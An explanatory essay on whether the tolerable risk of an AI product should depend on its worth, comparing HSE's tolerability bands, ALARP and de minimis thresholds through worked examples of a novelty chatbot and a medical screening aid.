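# Should acceptable AI risk depend on how much the application is worth?

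## What would it mean for acceptable risk to depend on an application's worth?

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, a company or a state will tolerate from an activity. Nearly everything useful carries some danger, so the regulators of factories, power stations, medicines and aircraft have had to decide how much to allow. They disagree about whether that amount should depend on the activity's purpose. One view is that people deserve the same protection whatever the activity is for, and another is that an activity may impose more risk if it does more good.

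This old disagreement now applies to artificial intelligence products of very unequal worth. Similar software can amuse a child through a talking toy or help a doctor find a tumour, and a general-purpose model (one that serves many uses of different value) can do both. If acceptable risk depends on worth, two products with the same chance of killing someone may deserve different treatment.

### Risk, benefit and tolerability

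Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Professional analysts often multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of its severity to get a single number, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). This number is convenient, but it is the same for one certain death as for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand deaths, which hides the difference between them. Some management standards also count good outcomes as part of risk. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that when people set limits on risk, the word normally covers only harm, and benefits are a reason for choosing one limit over another.

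Individual risk is the yearly chance that one exposed person dies or suffers some other stated harm. Societal risk is the harm expected across everyone exposed, including the chance of many victims at once. A product that carries a 1 in a million yearly risk of death adds little to any one user's chance of dying, yet among 500 million users it would kill about 500 people a year. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and a risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much estimated risk is acceptable.

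Benefits are harder to define. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, lists employment, cheaper production, personal convenience and the supply of electricity, food and water among the things for which people generally tolerate risk. Since convenience is on the list, small pleasures count too, including those of a novelty use, meaning one whose main benefit is amusement or curiosity. The word "novelty" describes only the benefit of such a use, which may be harmless or deadly.

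HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. The distinction goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, asked in 1986 for guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's response, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), defined tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it "so as to secure certain benefits", in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it stands. Under the definition of tolerability, a risk that brings no benefit cannot be tolerable, but the definition doesn't specify how much benefit is needed or who must receive it.

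### Four possible rules

The simplest rule sets one risk limit for every use. It rests on the idea that everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the activity achieves. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff grants that a single number would give designers a clear target and let a regulator's technical staff check compliance without making political and ethical decisions case by case. But he rejects the rule in *Acceptable Risk* (1994), arguing that people choose courses of action that have risks among their consequences, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver who overtakes a slow car, for example, accepts extra danger to arrive sooner. Fischhoff calls a uniform limit logically indefensible unless someone has decided, on principle, to ignore everything else about the technologies it covers. When the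 US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed existing standards in the 1980s, it found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases, and it named the advantages of the activity among the relevant considerations.

A second possibility is to set a fixed ceiling and a fixed floor on risk and let benefit count in between, as HSE's tolerability framework does. For members of the public, the ceiling is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and the floor is 1 in a million. For workers, the ceiling is 1 in 1,000. Above the ceiling, HSE would rule out the activity unless its operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Between the ceiling and the floor, people tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits, provided the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means roughly that every further precaution would cost far more than it is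 worth. Below the floor, HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the legal duty to take reasonable precautions continues, so the floor is not quite a de minimis line below which a risk can be ignored. The numbers are old, but HSE states on its current website that the framework has not changed and that it still relies on it.

The net-benefit test adds up an activity's benefits and harms across society and allows the activity if the total is positive, without fixed risk thresholds. Economists often defend this with the "potential Pareto" principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Fischhoff observes that the principle does not require them to actually do so. HSE separately objects that weighing only costs and benefits puts no upper bound on the risk that any one person may have to bear.

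An entry test is used to decide whether a use is worth having at all, before anyone considers how safe it can be made. In radiation protection, for example, the justification principle allows a practice only if it does more good than harm. An entry test can also reject a use on moral grounds that can't be expressed as a price, without adding up benefits and harms. A use that passes must still meet any later limits and safeguards. HSE lists "whether certain hazards should be entertained at all" among the considerations that any discussion of risk soon raises, but it has been reluctant to settle that question alone. On nuclear power, it left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits against the risks.

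### Two products with the same risk

Two invented products, A and B, show how the rules differ. Both reach 1 million people and expose each person to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, so each product is expected to cause 10 deaths a year. Product A is a novelty chatbot worth $20 million a year to its users. Product B is a screening aid that prevents 100 deaths a year. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing a death is worth $5 million.

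A then does 10 × $5 million = $50 million of harm a year and provides $20 million of enjoyment, for a net loss of $30 million. B does the same amount of harm, but preventing 100 deaths is worth 100 × $5 million = $500 million, so B has a net gain of $450 million.

The shared risk falls within the range that HSE uses for the public. It is a tenth of the ceiling and ten times the floor, and it equals the benchmark that HSE adopted for the individual risk from new nuclear power stations.

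| Rule | Product A (novelty chatbot) | Product B (screening aid) |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for every use | Allowed if the limit is 1 in 10,000; refused if it is 1 in a million | Same answer as A, whatever the limit |
| Ceiling and floor, with benefit counting in between | Between the lines; its small benefit tells against it | Between the lines; its large benefit supports it |
| Net-benefit test | Refused (minus $30 million) | Allowed (plus $450 million) |
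| Entry test | Refused if amusement cannot justify 10 deaths a year | Admitted, then subject to limits and safeguards |

A single limit strict enough to stop A would also stop B, and without B, 90 more people would die each year on balance. Someone who favours a single limit could reply that the ten people B kills have as good a claim to protection as the ten A kills, and that they don't lose it because B helps others. Whether that reply is convincing depends a good deal on who the ten people are.

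The verdict under the ceiling and floor is less certain than the table suggests. If benefit counts between the two limits, A probably fails. But if the maker of an application in the middle band only has to add every reasonable safeguard, A can pass and still kill ten people a year.

The net-benefit test can itself be written as a limit, one that moves with the use. Let *W* be the yearly benefit in dollars, *N* the number of people exposed and *V* the value of preventing a death. The activity breaks even when the individual risk equals

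*W* ÷ (*N* × *V*).

For A, this gives $20 million ÷ (1 million × $5 million), or 4 in a million. For B, with a benefit of $500 million, it gives 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, which happens to equal HSE's ceiling. If acceptable risk depends on worth in this way, B can be 25 times as dangerous as A before it stops being worthwhile.

The result for A, the chatbot, is less robust than the result for B because it depends on the value placed on a life. At any value below $2 million, A's benefits would exceed its harms. B saves more people than it kills, so its result holds whatever value is used. Comparisons are less robust when the benefit is enjoyment and the harm is death, because someone has to decide how to convert one into the other.

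### Judging a safeguard and judging an activity

Much confusion about whether benefits count comes from treating two decisions as one: whether a further safeguard is worth its cost, and whether the activity is worth the risk that remains.

Suppose A's maker could install a filter that costs $2 million a year and cuts deaths from ten to five. Preventing five deaths is worth $25 million, so the filter is well worth buying. But the product would still produce a net loss of $7 million, because its $20 million of enjoyment is less than the $25 million of remaining harm plus the $2 million for the filter. A firm could therefore truthfully report that its safety spending was well judged while selling a product that did more harm than good.

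The opposite case is just as possible. The cheapest remaining safeguard for either product might cost $100 million a year and prevent one death, and few people would insist on it. This is no great worry for B, which is plainly worth its residual risk. But with A, ten people would still die every year for the sake of a novelty after its maker had taken every sensible precaution, and assessing safeguards one by one would not reveal the problem.

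HSE's "utility-based" criterion is a comparison of this narrower kind, between what a preventive measure achieves and what it costs. The activity's worth is not part of this comparison, but it can be included by treating withdrawal as a safeguard. Taking A off the market costs $20 million in lost enjoyment and prevents $50 million of harm, so on these figures it is a precaution worth taking. There is precedent for this in HSE's discussion of flammable materials, which includes not storing the substance among the practical control measures.

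### Setting a threshold and applying it

Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a ceiling on risk should take benefits into account. They read the statement that risks above the ceiling are unacceptable whatever the benefits as an instruction for using the ceiling, not a refusal to consider worth at all. On their reading, an inspector checking a plant against the ceiling should not reconsider the plant's benefits.

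HSE's criterion for accidents with many victims shows how this can happen. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived the figure from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. An official can apply the figure to another site without considering what that site produces. But the figure came from a judgement about how much danger the country would tolerate from industry it already had. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

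The same caution applies to the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, which HSE framed for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". That justification can apply to a power station but not to a novelty chatbot, so it would not support using the same ceiling for the chatbot. Fischhoff objects to standards that leave this reasoning unstated, because nobody can judge whether a trade-off is appropriate without seeing the benefits. A regulator could meet this objection and keep enforcement simple by setting a threshold for each class of use, publishing the reasons, and then applying each threshold without further argument about worth.

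### Who benefits, who is exposed and who profits

The calculations so far have treated society as if it were one person. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, instead begins by sorting people into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person may have several of these roles, but often they fall to different people. HSE notes, for example, that a dam endangers those who live below it and supplies others further away.

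If A's users are the only people at risk, each gets $20 worth of amusement a year and bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, priced at $50 if a life is valued at $5 million. That looks like a poor bargain, though a well-informed adult might still choose it, as people choose to climb mountains. If the deaths fall on bystanders, or on children too young to weigh the danger, the total benefit and harm are the same, but the risk can no longer be defended as a choice made by the people who bear it.

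B has a similar problem, hidden by its large surplus. If its effects are spread evenly, each person has a 100 in a million chance of being saved and a 10 in a million chance of being killed, so B improves everyone's prospects. Suppose instead that all the people saved are over 60 and that the deaths come from needless procedures on younger patients after false alarms. The net benefit is still $450 million. Fischhoff proposes a stricter standard, that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society, and B would fail it. He would not automatically ban such a product, but its promoters would have to either improve the bargain for the people who lose by it or show why it deserves an exception.

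The company that sells the product is a third party with its own interests. Its revenue from A is largely a transfer from its users, so it cannot simply be added to the $20 million that the chatbot is worth to them. The company can make a large profit from a product that leaves society worse off, provided that others bear the cost of the deaths. It may also be the one that estimates the risk, describes the benefit and decides on release. Hansson's method includes looking for ethically troubling combinations of roles, and a decision-maker who benefits while others bear the risk is an obvious candidate.

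## Does "as low as reasonably practicable" take an activity's worth into account?

British safety law requires a company to keep reducing the risks of its activities until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Statutes express this duty as "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers usually call it ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same tests to both phrases. ALARP is mainly a rule for judging safeguards, and the law rarely requires a company to show that its product is worth having. But HSE also defines tolerable risk by reference to benefits, so an activity's worth may play a part.

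### From a mine road to a national framework

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". He said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes the duty only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. Neither judge mentions the value of the coal in the passages that HSE quotes.

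The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made reasonable practicability the general standard for employers' duties to their workers and the public. In 1988 HSE set the duty within a wider framework for nuclear power stations. HSE revised the framework in 1992 and in 2001 extended it to all the hazards HSE regulates. The ceilings and floor from the previous section, which are yearly risks of death to one person, divide the framework into three bands.

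| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty continues |

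HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE set the ceiling for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The floor was close to the chance of being electrocuted at home.

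HSE concedes that the upper limits on risk rarely restrict an activity. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. So ALARP is the practical constraint on most dangerous work.

### How much is grossly disproportionate?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the legal test into a calculation. A company may leave out a safeguard if its cost divided by the monetary value of the harm it prevents is greater than a "disproportion factor", which starts at 1 and rises with the risk.

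Neither the courts nor HSE has supplied a formula for deciding when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from the ratios of cost to benefit it gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

The checklist works through an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340 more. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 for preventing a death, eliminating the deaths is worth

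20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

Injuries bring the total to £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk, and it would have to justify using any smaller factor. The accident could kill 20 people, but it is very unlikely, so the amount seems small.

A company may include installation, maintenance and lost production in the cost of a safeguard, but it must subtract any money the safeguard saves. HSE disregards the company's ability to pay and the project's financial viability, so that every firm faces the same standard. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

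### The same safeguard for a chatbot and a screening aid

We can apply this test to products A and B from the previous section. A is the novelty chatbot worth $20 million a year to its users, and B is the screening aid that prevents 100 deaths a year, a benefit worth $500 million. Each product kills ten people a year.

Suppose that a safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut the deaths from either product to four. Preventing six deaths at $5 million each is worth $30 million. The cost equals the gain, so it is not disproportionate. Both makers must therefore fit the safeguard, even though B is worth 25 times as much as A.

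Now suppose that the safeguard also makes each product less useful, removing a fifth of its benefit.

| | Product A (novelty chatbot) | Product B (screening aid) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefit lost | $4 million | $100 million |
| Total sacrifice | $34 million | $130 million |
| Value of deaths prevented | $30 million | $30 million |
| Sacrifice ÷ gain | 1.1 | 4.3 |
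| With a disproportion factor of 3 | Must fit it | Need not fit it |

ALARP now requires the safeguard for A but not for B, only because the safeguard would destroy more of B's worth. ALARP compares a safeguard's cost with its gain, so it counts only the part of an activity's worth that the safeguard would destroy. With the safeguard fitted, chatbot A provides $16 million of enjoyment and does $20 million of harm, not counting the $30 million spent on safety. Its maker has still complied fully with ALARP, without anyone having to decide whether A should exist.

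In practice A would probably disappear, since few companies would spend $30 million a year protecting a product that its users value at $20 million. Expensive safeguards can drive low-value products off the market because a company can't refuse a safeguard on the grounds that it would make the product unviable. But this is a haphazard way of judging worth, because it depends on what the company earns and works only when there is a safeguard that is both effective and expensive.

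B raises a different difficulty because its benefit is lives saved. The safeguard would take away a fifth of that benefit, so it would save six people and lose 20. Under the disproportion factor, B's maker does not have to fit it. But if the safeguard removed only a tenth of B's benefit, the sacrifice would be $80 million, which is less than three times the gain. The maker would then have to fit a device that saved six people and lost ten.

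HSE's rule on transferred risks may prevent this, because under it companies should not introduce a measure whose own risks exceed those it prevents. HSE's examples are fumes vented towards the public and scaffolders who might fall while putting up protection for passers-by. It is debatable whether a missed diagnosis is the same kind of risk.

### Whose losses count as a sacrifice?

A company may not be able to count worth even in this limited way. HSE accepts only costs that fall on the company itself, not those that fall on others, such as members of the public. Patients lose most when B becomes less accurate. If B's maker lost only $20 million in sales, its sacrifice would be $50 million instead of $130 million, the ratio would fall to 1.7, and the maker would have to fit the safeguard after all.

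HSE can take a wider view when it considers new rules. Its list of a regulation's possible costs includes consumers' loss of convenience and choice, for example from a product ban. The figures in the table are therefore closer to a regulator's calculation than to one a company could offer in its own defence.

### Tolerating a risk "to secure benefits"

This account of ALARP seems to clash with HSE's definition of tolerable risk, and HSE's documents bring in benefits elsewhere too. HSE's description of how far an operator must reduce a risk in the middle band includes the words "bearing in mind the benefits flowing from its acceptance". Even a yearly risk of 1 in a million worries people unless they gain something from it. HSE observes that electricity carries about that much risk and saves many more lives than it takes. HSE also lets emergency crews enter the unacceptable band for short periods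 to save lives. If an activity's benefits cannot justify its risks, the framework requires HSE to consider banning it.

HSE's overall framework allows some consideration of an activity's worth, but its guidance to inspectors on ALARP allows very little. If a company could not achieve the "very essence or ethos" of its business without a particular design, HSE could not stop the business by rejecting that design. The inspector would have to ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

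This limits how far withdrawal can be treated as just another safeguard. An inspector may be able to insist on a safer ingredient or design, but has much less power to conclude that the whole product is not worth its risks. For A, a lot would depend on how its essence was described. A chatbot limited to prepared replies might do if the point is to amuse people, but if the point is free conversation about anything, HSE would have to take that as its starting point.

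HSE's few outright bans did not depend on an activity's worth either. The examples it gave in 2001 include 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, and certain lead glazes for pottery. Both were very hard to control and had alternatives, so banning the glazes did not require a judgement about the worth of pottery. A ban on employing under-18s in some lead work was based on public concern about young people.

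Concern for the young also explains why Britain began licensing adventure activity providers after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historical risk of death was low. Cases like these suggest that rules can tighten more readily because of who is exposed to the risk than because an activity lacks benefit.

HSE's definition is best read as explaining why society tolerates risks in the middle band. On this reading, HSE assumes that someone has already judged the activity worth having. HSE expected Parliament and the public to make that judgement for nuclear power, but perhaps nobody makes it for a novelty chatbot.

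### Objections to ALARP

Critics complain that ALARP favours existing industry practice. HSE compares each new precaution with the present situation, and its inspectors mostly check a company's precautions against established good practice. An old plant can legally have more residual risk than a new one, because altering it costs more.

HSE replies that a universal practice is not necessarily a good one, and that the standard rises as technology improves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees British nuclear sites, adds in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that good practice is usually only a starting point for novel hazards. An AI company could not satisfy either regulator merely by pointing out that its rivals do the same. The objection still has some force, but it is also a reason to examine products early. HSE notes that refusing permission for houses near a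 chemical plant is cheap compared with making an existing development safer. Refusing permission for an AI product that nobody yet relies on is likely to be cheap, too, compared with making an established one safer.

Critics also object to the value placed on a life. HSE borrowed its figure from the transport department, which had proposed £500,000 in 1987 prices. The department chose the very bottom of the range that researchers had found, to avoid too large a jump from earlier values. By 2001 the figure was about £1 million, and HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and HSE insists that it is not the price of anyone's life.

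A company can at least test how much the result depends on the value it assigns to a life. With a disproportion factor of 3, A's maker must fit the second safeguard at any value above about $1.9 million per death. B's maker is excused at every value, because the safeguard loses 20 lives to save six, which is more than three times as many. The value of life matters most when a company weighs money or amusement against deaths, as the maker of a novelty product usually does.

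A more serious problem for AI is that ALARP seems to need risk estimates. Nuclear engineers can base theirs on records of how often components fail, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of the risks from advanced AI still highly unreliable. They recommend using them to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

But ALARP depends less on numbers than the worked examples suggest. ONR describes the test as mainly qualitative. The operator must say what more it could do and why it should not do it. Where the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. HSE also warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If they are, a safeguard cannot clearly be rejected when its ratio of cost to benefit is less than three times the disproportion factor. B's ratio of 4.3 is less than one and a half times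 its disproportion factor of 3, so HSE would probably not be persuaded that the safeguard could be left out unless B's maker had used cautious figures throughout. Poor data therefore tend to lead to more safeguards, which seems right, but this does not settle whether the product is worth its remaining risk.

Others object that the bias towards safety is excessive. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review commissioned by the British government, recommended legislation to replace it with a test of whether safety measures are proportionate to the level of risk, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The government accepted all of the taskforce's recommendations in early 2026, though the Dalton Nuclear Institute's *A radical reset* found little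 detail on how the government would carry them out.

If "proportionate" came to mean that a safeguard's cost must not exceed its gain, A's maker would no longer have to fit the second safeguard, which costs $34 million for a gain of $30 million. B's maker is excused under either test, so on these figures the reform would help only the maker of the less valuable product.

### ALARA and "as far as possible"

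Radiation protection uses a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies it to the size of doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure, "economic and social factors being taken into account". HSE regards ALARA and ALARP as the same idea and applies the gross disproportion test to both. However, the IAEA's *Justification and optimization* places ALARA after a separate decision that the practice does more good than harm, whereas a company can apply ALARP even if no one has made that decision.

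A requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" leaves less room to consider cost than "as low as reasonably practicable" does. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts that European medical device rules required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, with no room for economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Drafters of the EU's AI Act later argued over the same phrase.

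The current medical device rules do set one limit on reducing a risk, which is that it must not worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. This limit takes the device's worth into account, but read literally it can give odd results. B originally prevents 100 deaths and causes ten, a ratio of 10 to 1. With the second safeguard it prevents 80 and causes four, a ratio of 20 to 1. Because the ratio doubles, the manufacturer would have to fit the safeguard, even though the net number of lives saved would fall from 90 to 76.

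## Are some risks too small to matter, however trivial the use?

The duty to take reasonable precautions still applies below HSE's floor of 1 in a million a year. A de minimis rule instead treats a small enough risk as zero. The name comes from the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". If such a rule is sound, an application's worth doesn't matter once its risk is below the threshold, and a novelty chatbot below it should be allowed as freely as a screening aid.

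### Ignoring an outcome and exempting a risk

In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler calls a decision procedure "de minimis" if it depends on whether an outcome's probability is below some low threshold. One version ignores improbable outcomes. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, has designed many levees to hold back the "100-year flood", which a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year, and has planned as though no larger flood could happen. Another version exempts an activity from regulation if its risk to each person is small enough, as US agencies do with many cancer-causing chemicals.

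Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient who takes a medicine with serious side effects has decided that the benefits outweigh them. A de minimis rule excludes small risks before any such comparison is made, as the philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle*.

### Where one in a million came from

The best-known threshold, a 1 in a million chance of cancer over a lifetime, came from US rules on livestock drugs. The law allowed farmers to give animals cancer-causing drugs only if no residue remained in the food, but chemists can never confirm that a residue is totally absent. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* explains that, read strictly, the exception could never have applied. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore had to decide what "no residue" should mean. It set the limit at a lifetime risk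 of 1 in 100 million in 1973 and raised it to 1 in a million in 1977, according to the research notes *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*. The 1 in a million limit is still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

Other agencies use similar thresholds for different purposes. Adler reports that the Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if the added lifetime cancer risk is below 1 in a million. The workplace safety regulator does not act on risks substantially below 1 in 1,000 over a working life. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator could regulate benzene only after finding a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* credits that decision with pushing agencies towards numerical estimates.

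The same numerical limit is much stricter when it applies to a lifetime rather than a year. A lifetime risk of 1 in a million is about 1 in 70 million a year over 70 years, so HSE's floor of 1 in a million a year is about 70 times as lenient as FDA's line. The gap is even wider because FDA counts cancers, while HSE counts deaths.

### The colours that Congress could do without

American law on colour additives makes no exception for tiny cancer risks. The Delaney Clause of 1960 bars the FDA from approving any colour that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1986 the FDA nevertheless approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison made by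 mould, every 250 days is riskier than using either dye. The FDA claimed an inherent power to disregard risks this small.

The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no de minimis exception. The court suggested that Congress had been alarmed about cancer and had also seen little value in colour additives. Representative Delaney had told a hearing that they had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal", and a colleague was willing to give up bright lipsticks if manufacturers could not make them safely. The court added that nobody could have considered a ban on common foods a trivial loss.

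In this case, a low opinion of the product's worth seems to have helped remove the exemption altogether. Removing it can increase risk. The court observed that a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a 1 in 20 million risk might switch to a toxic dye with a 1 in 10 million risk, because the clause covered only cancer.

### How a near-certain death can disappear

It is hard to say how small a risk must be to be exempt. Lundgren and Stefánsson recount how the philosopher Martin Peterson, in *What is a de minimis risk?* (2002), rejected three ways of setting the limit. It can't be based on natural levels of risk, because some natural risks, such as radon, are serious. It can't be based on whether scientists can detect the harm, because that depends on how common that kind of harm already is. And any exact number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1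 in a million is negligible but one a thousandth of a percent higher is not. Peterson concluded that the limit is vague, though some risks clearly fall below it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think a vague limit fails too, because a large risk can be split into many small ones. Suppose a product exposes 5 million people to a 1 in a million yearly risk of death. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is 1 in 1,000, and the town council might reasonably ignore it. But if the councils of 5,000 such towns all do the same, together they ignore a chance of over 99% that at least one person dies.

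A regulator could try to fix this by applying the rule to everyone at once, but would then have to include future users and other products that might add to the risk. That would take more foresight than any regulator has, and the rule was meant to save effort.

The result also depends on how an analyst describes the outcomes. Suppose a talking toy could cause a death in 50 ways, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million. Listed separately, all 50 are below 1 in a million, but "death caused by the toy" has a probability of 5 in a million. Adler warns that outcomes ignored one by one can have a substantial total probability. The unit of exposure also matters. A risk of 1 in 100 million per message sounds negligible, but someone who sends ten messages a day faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 27,000.

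Even a correctly described small risk may be worth avoiding. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The safer paint is plainly better, but a rule that ignores the risk completely would rate them equal. It would also excuse a manufacturer from adding a safeguard that cost nothing. This objection does not affect HSE's floor, because the duty to take reasonable precautions still applies below it.

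### Small risks across 300 million users

The gap between individual and societal risk matters most for products with many users. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* illustrates it with a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which means 0.001 expected deaths among 1,000 people but 230 among 230 million, the US population when the chapter appeared. For a chatbot with 300 million users, the figure is

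300,000,000 × 0.000001 = 300 expected deaths a year.

That many deaths is not trivial, and Adler argues in *Against 'Individual Risk'* that regulators should take the size of the exposed population into account. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, which favours formal exemption levels, also recommends that agencies consider both individual and population risk when setting those levels. If a regulator exempted only products expected to cause less than one death a year, this chatbot's individual risk would have to be below 1 in 300 million.

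The chatbot could still be worth having. At $5 million per death, it does $1.5 billion of harm a year, or $5 per user. If each user gets $20 worth of amusement from it, as with product A, the total benefit is $6 billion. But then the risk is acceptable because a modest benefit outweighs it, not because it is too small to count. Suppose a $10 million filter would halve the deaths, preventing $750 million of harm. ALARP would require the filter, while a full de minimis exemption would not.

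Now suppose that the same 300 million people use many separate products, each just below the line.

| Products used by each person | Added yearly risk of death per person | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 300 |
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 300,000 |

At 100 products the added risk reaches HSE's ceiling for the public, and at 1,000 it is ten times that ceiling, yet every product is still exempt. These totals assume that each product adds its own risk, but time spent with one chatbot often replaces time spent with another, and few people would regularly use 1,000 of them. On the other hand, a fault in a general-purpose model could affect every product built on it, so treating the products as separate may be misleading.

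A regulator can allow for this by setting a lower threshold where there are many sources of risk. According to the National Academies, the FDA does so for food additives, while proposed thresholds for radiation are higher because radiation has fewer sources. If a total annual risk of death of 1 in a million were divided equally among 1,000 AI products, each would be allowed 1 in a billion, or 0.3 expected deaths a year among 300 million users. A company would probably struggle to show that its product met such a limit.

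### Limited time and abnormal events

The best argument for exemptions is that any time regulators spend on tiny risks is time they cannot spend on large ones. Adler thinks a perfectly rational official would not need a de minimis rule, but he accepts that real officials might. A quick check of individual risk can save effort when it replaces a full analysis, but he cannot find a sound method for deciding which shortcuts are accurate enough.

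The saving also disappears if measuring the risk is the expensive part. FDA could call its two dyes harmless only after animal tests and a full risk assessment, which is why the D.C. Circuit doubted that an exemption would spare the agency any work. The risk researchers Aven and Seif still defend the principle as useful in practice, a defence that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

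Martin Smith offers a different reply in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), which is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal instead of those that are merely improbable. A particular lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson have objected to this version too, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Whoever is right, Smith's test would probably let developers of large AI products ignore fewer risks than a numerical threshold would. Among 300 million users, some will be suicidal or very young, so a dangerous answer to one of them may be rare without being abnormal.

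### Should a trivial use get the exemption?

Adler raises a moral objection that applies directly to low-value products. He imagines someone who, for thrills, exposes another person to a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb does explode, the low odds hardly seem to excuse the killing. Exempting small risks regardless of what the activity is worth would protect this conduct along with useful activities.

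Adler also imagines a polluting process that saves $70 million a year and kills ten people, which is $60 million of harm if a death is priced at $6 million. He supposes that someone who imposes a risk of death on others needs benefits well above the harm, so a ratio of 7 to 6 is not enough. Cutting the deaths a hundredfold while keeping the savings raises the ratio to 700 to 6, which might be enough. But if the savings also fall a hundredfold, the ratio returns to 7 to 6, and the process is no easier to justify than before, even though the highest individual risk is now only 1 in a million.

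A novelty chatbot is not much like the bomb, because its users choose and enjoy it. The two are more alike when the chatbot's risk falls on bystanders, or on children who cannot judge it.

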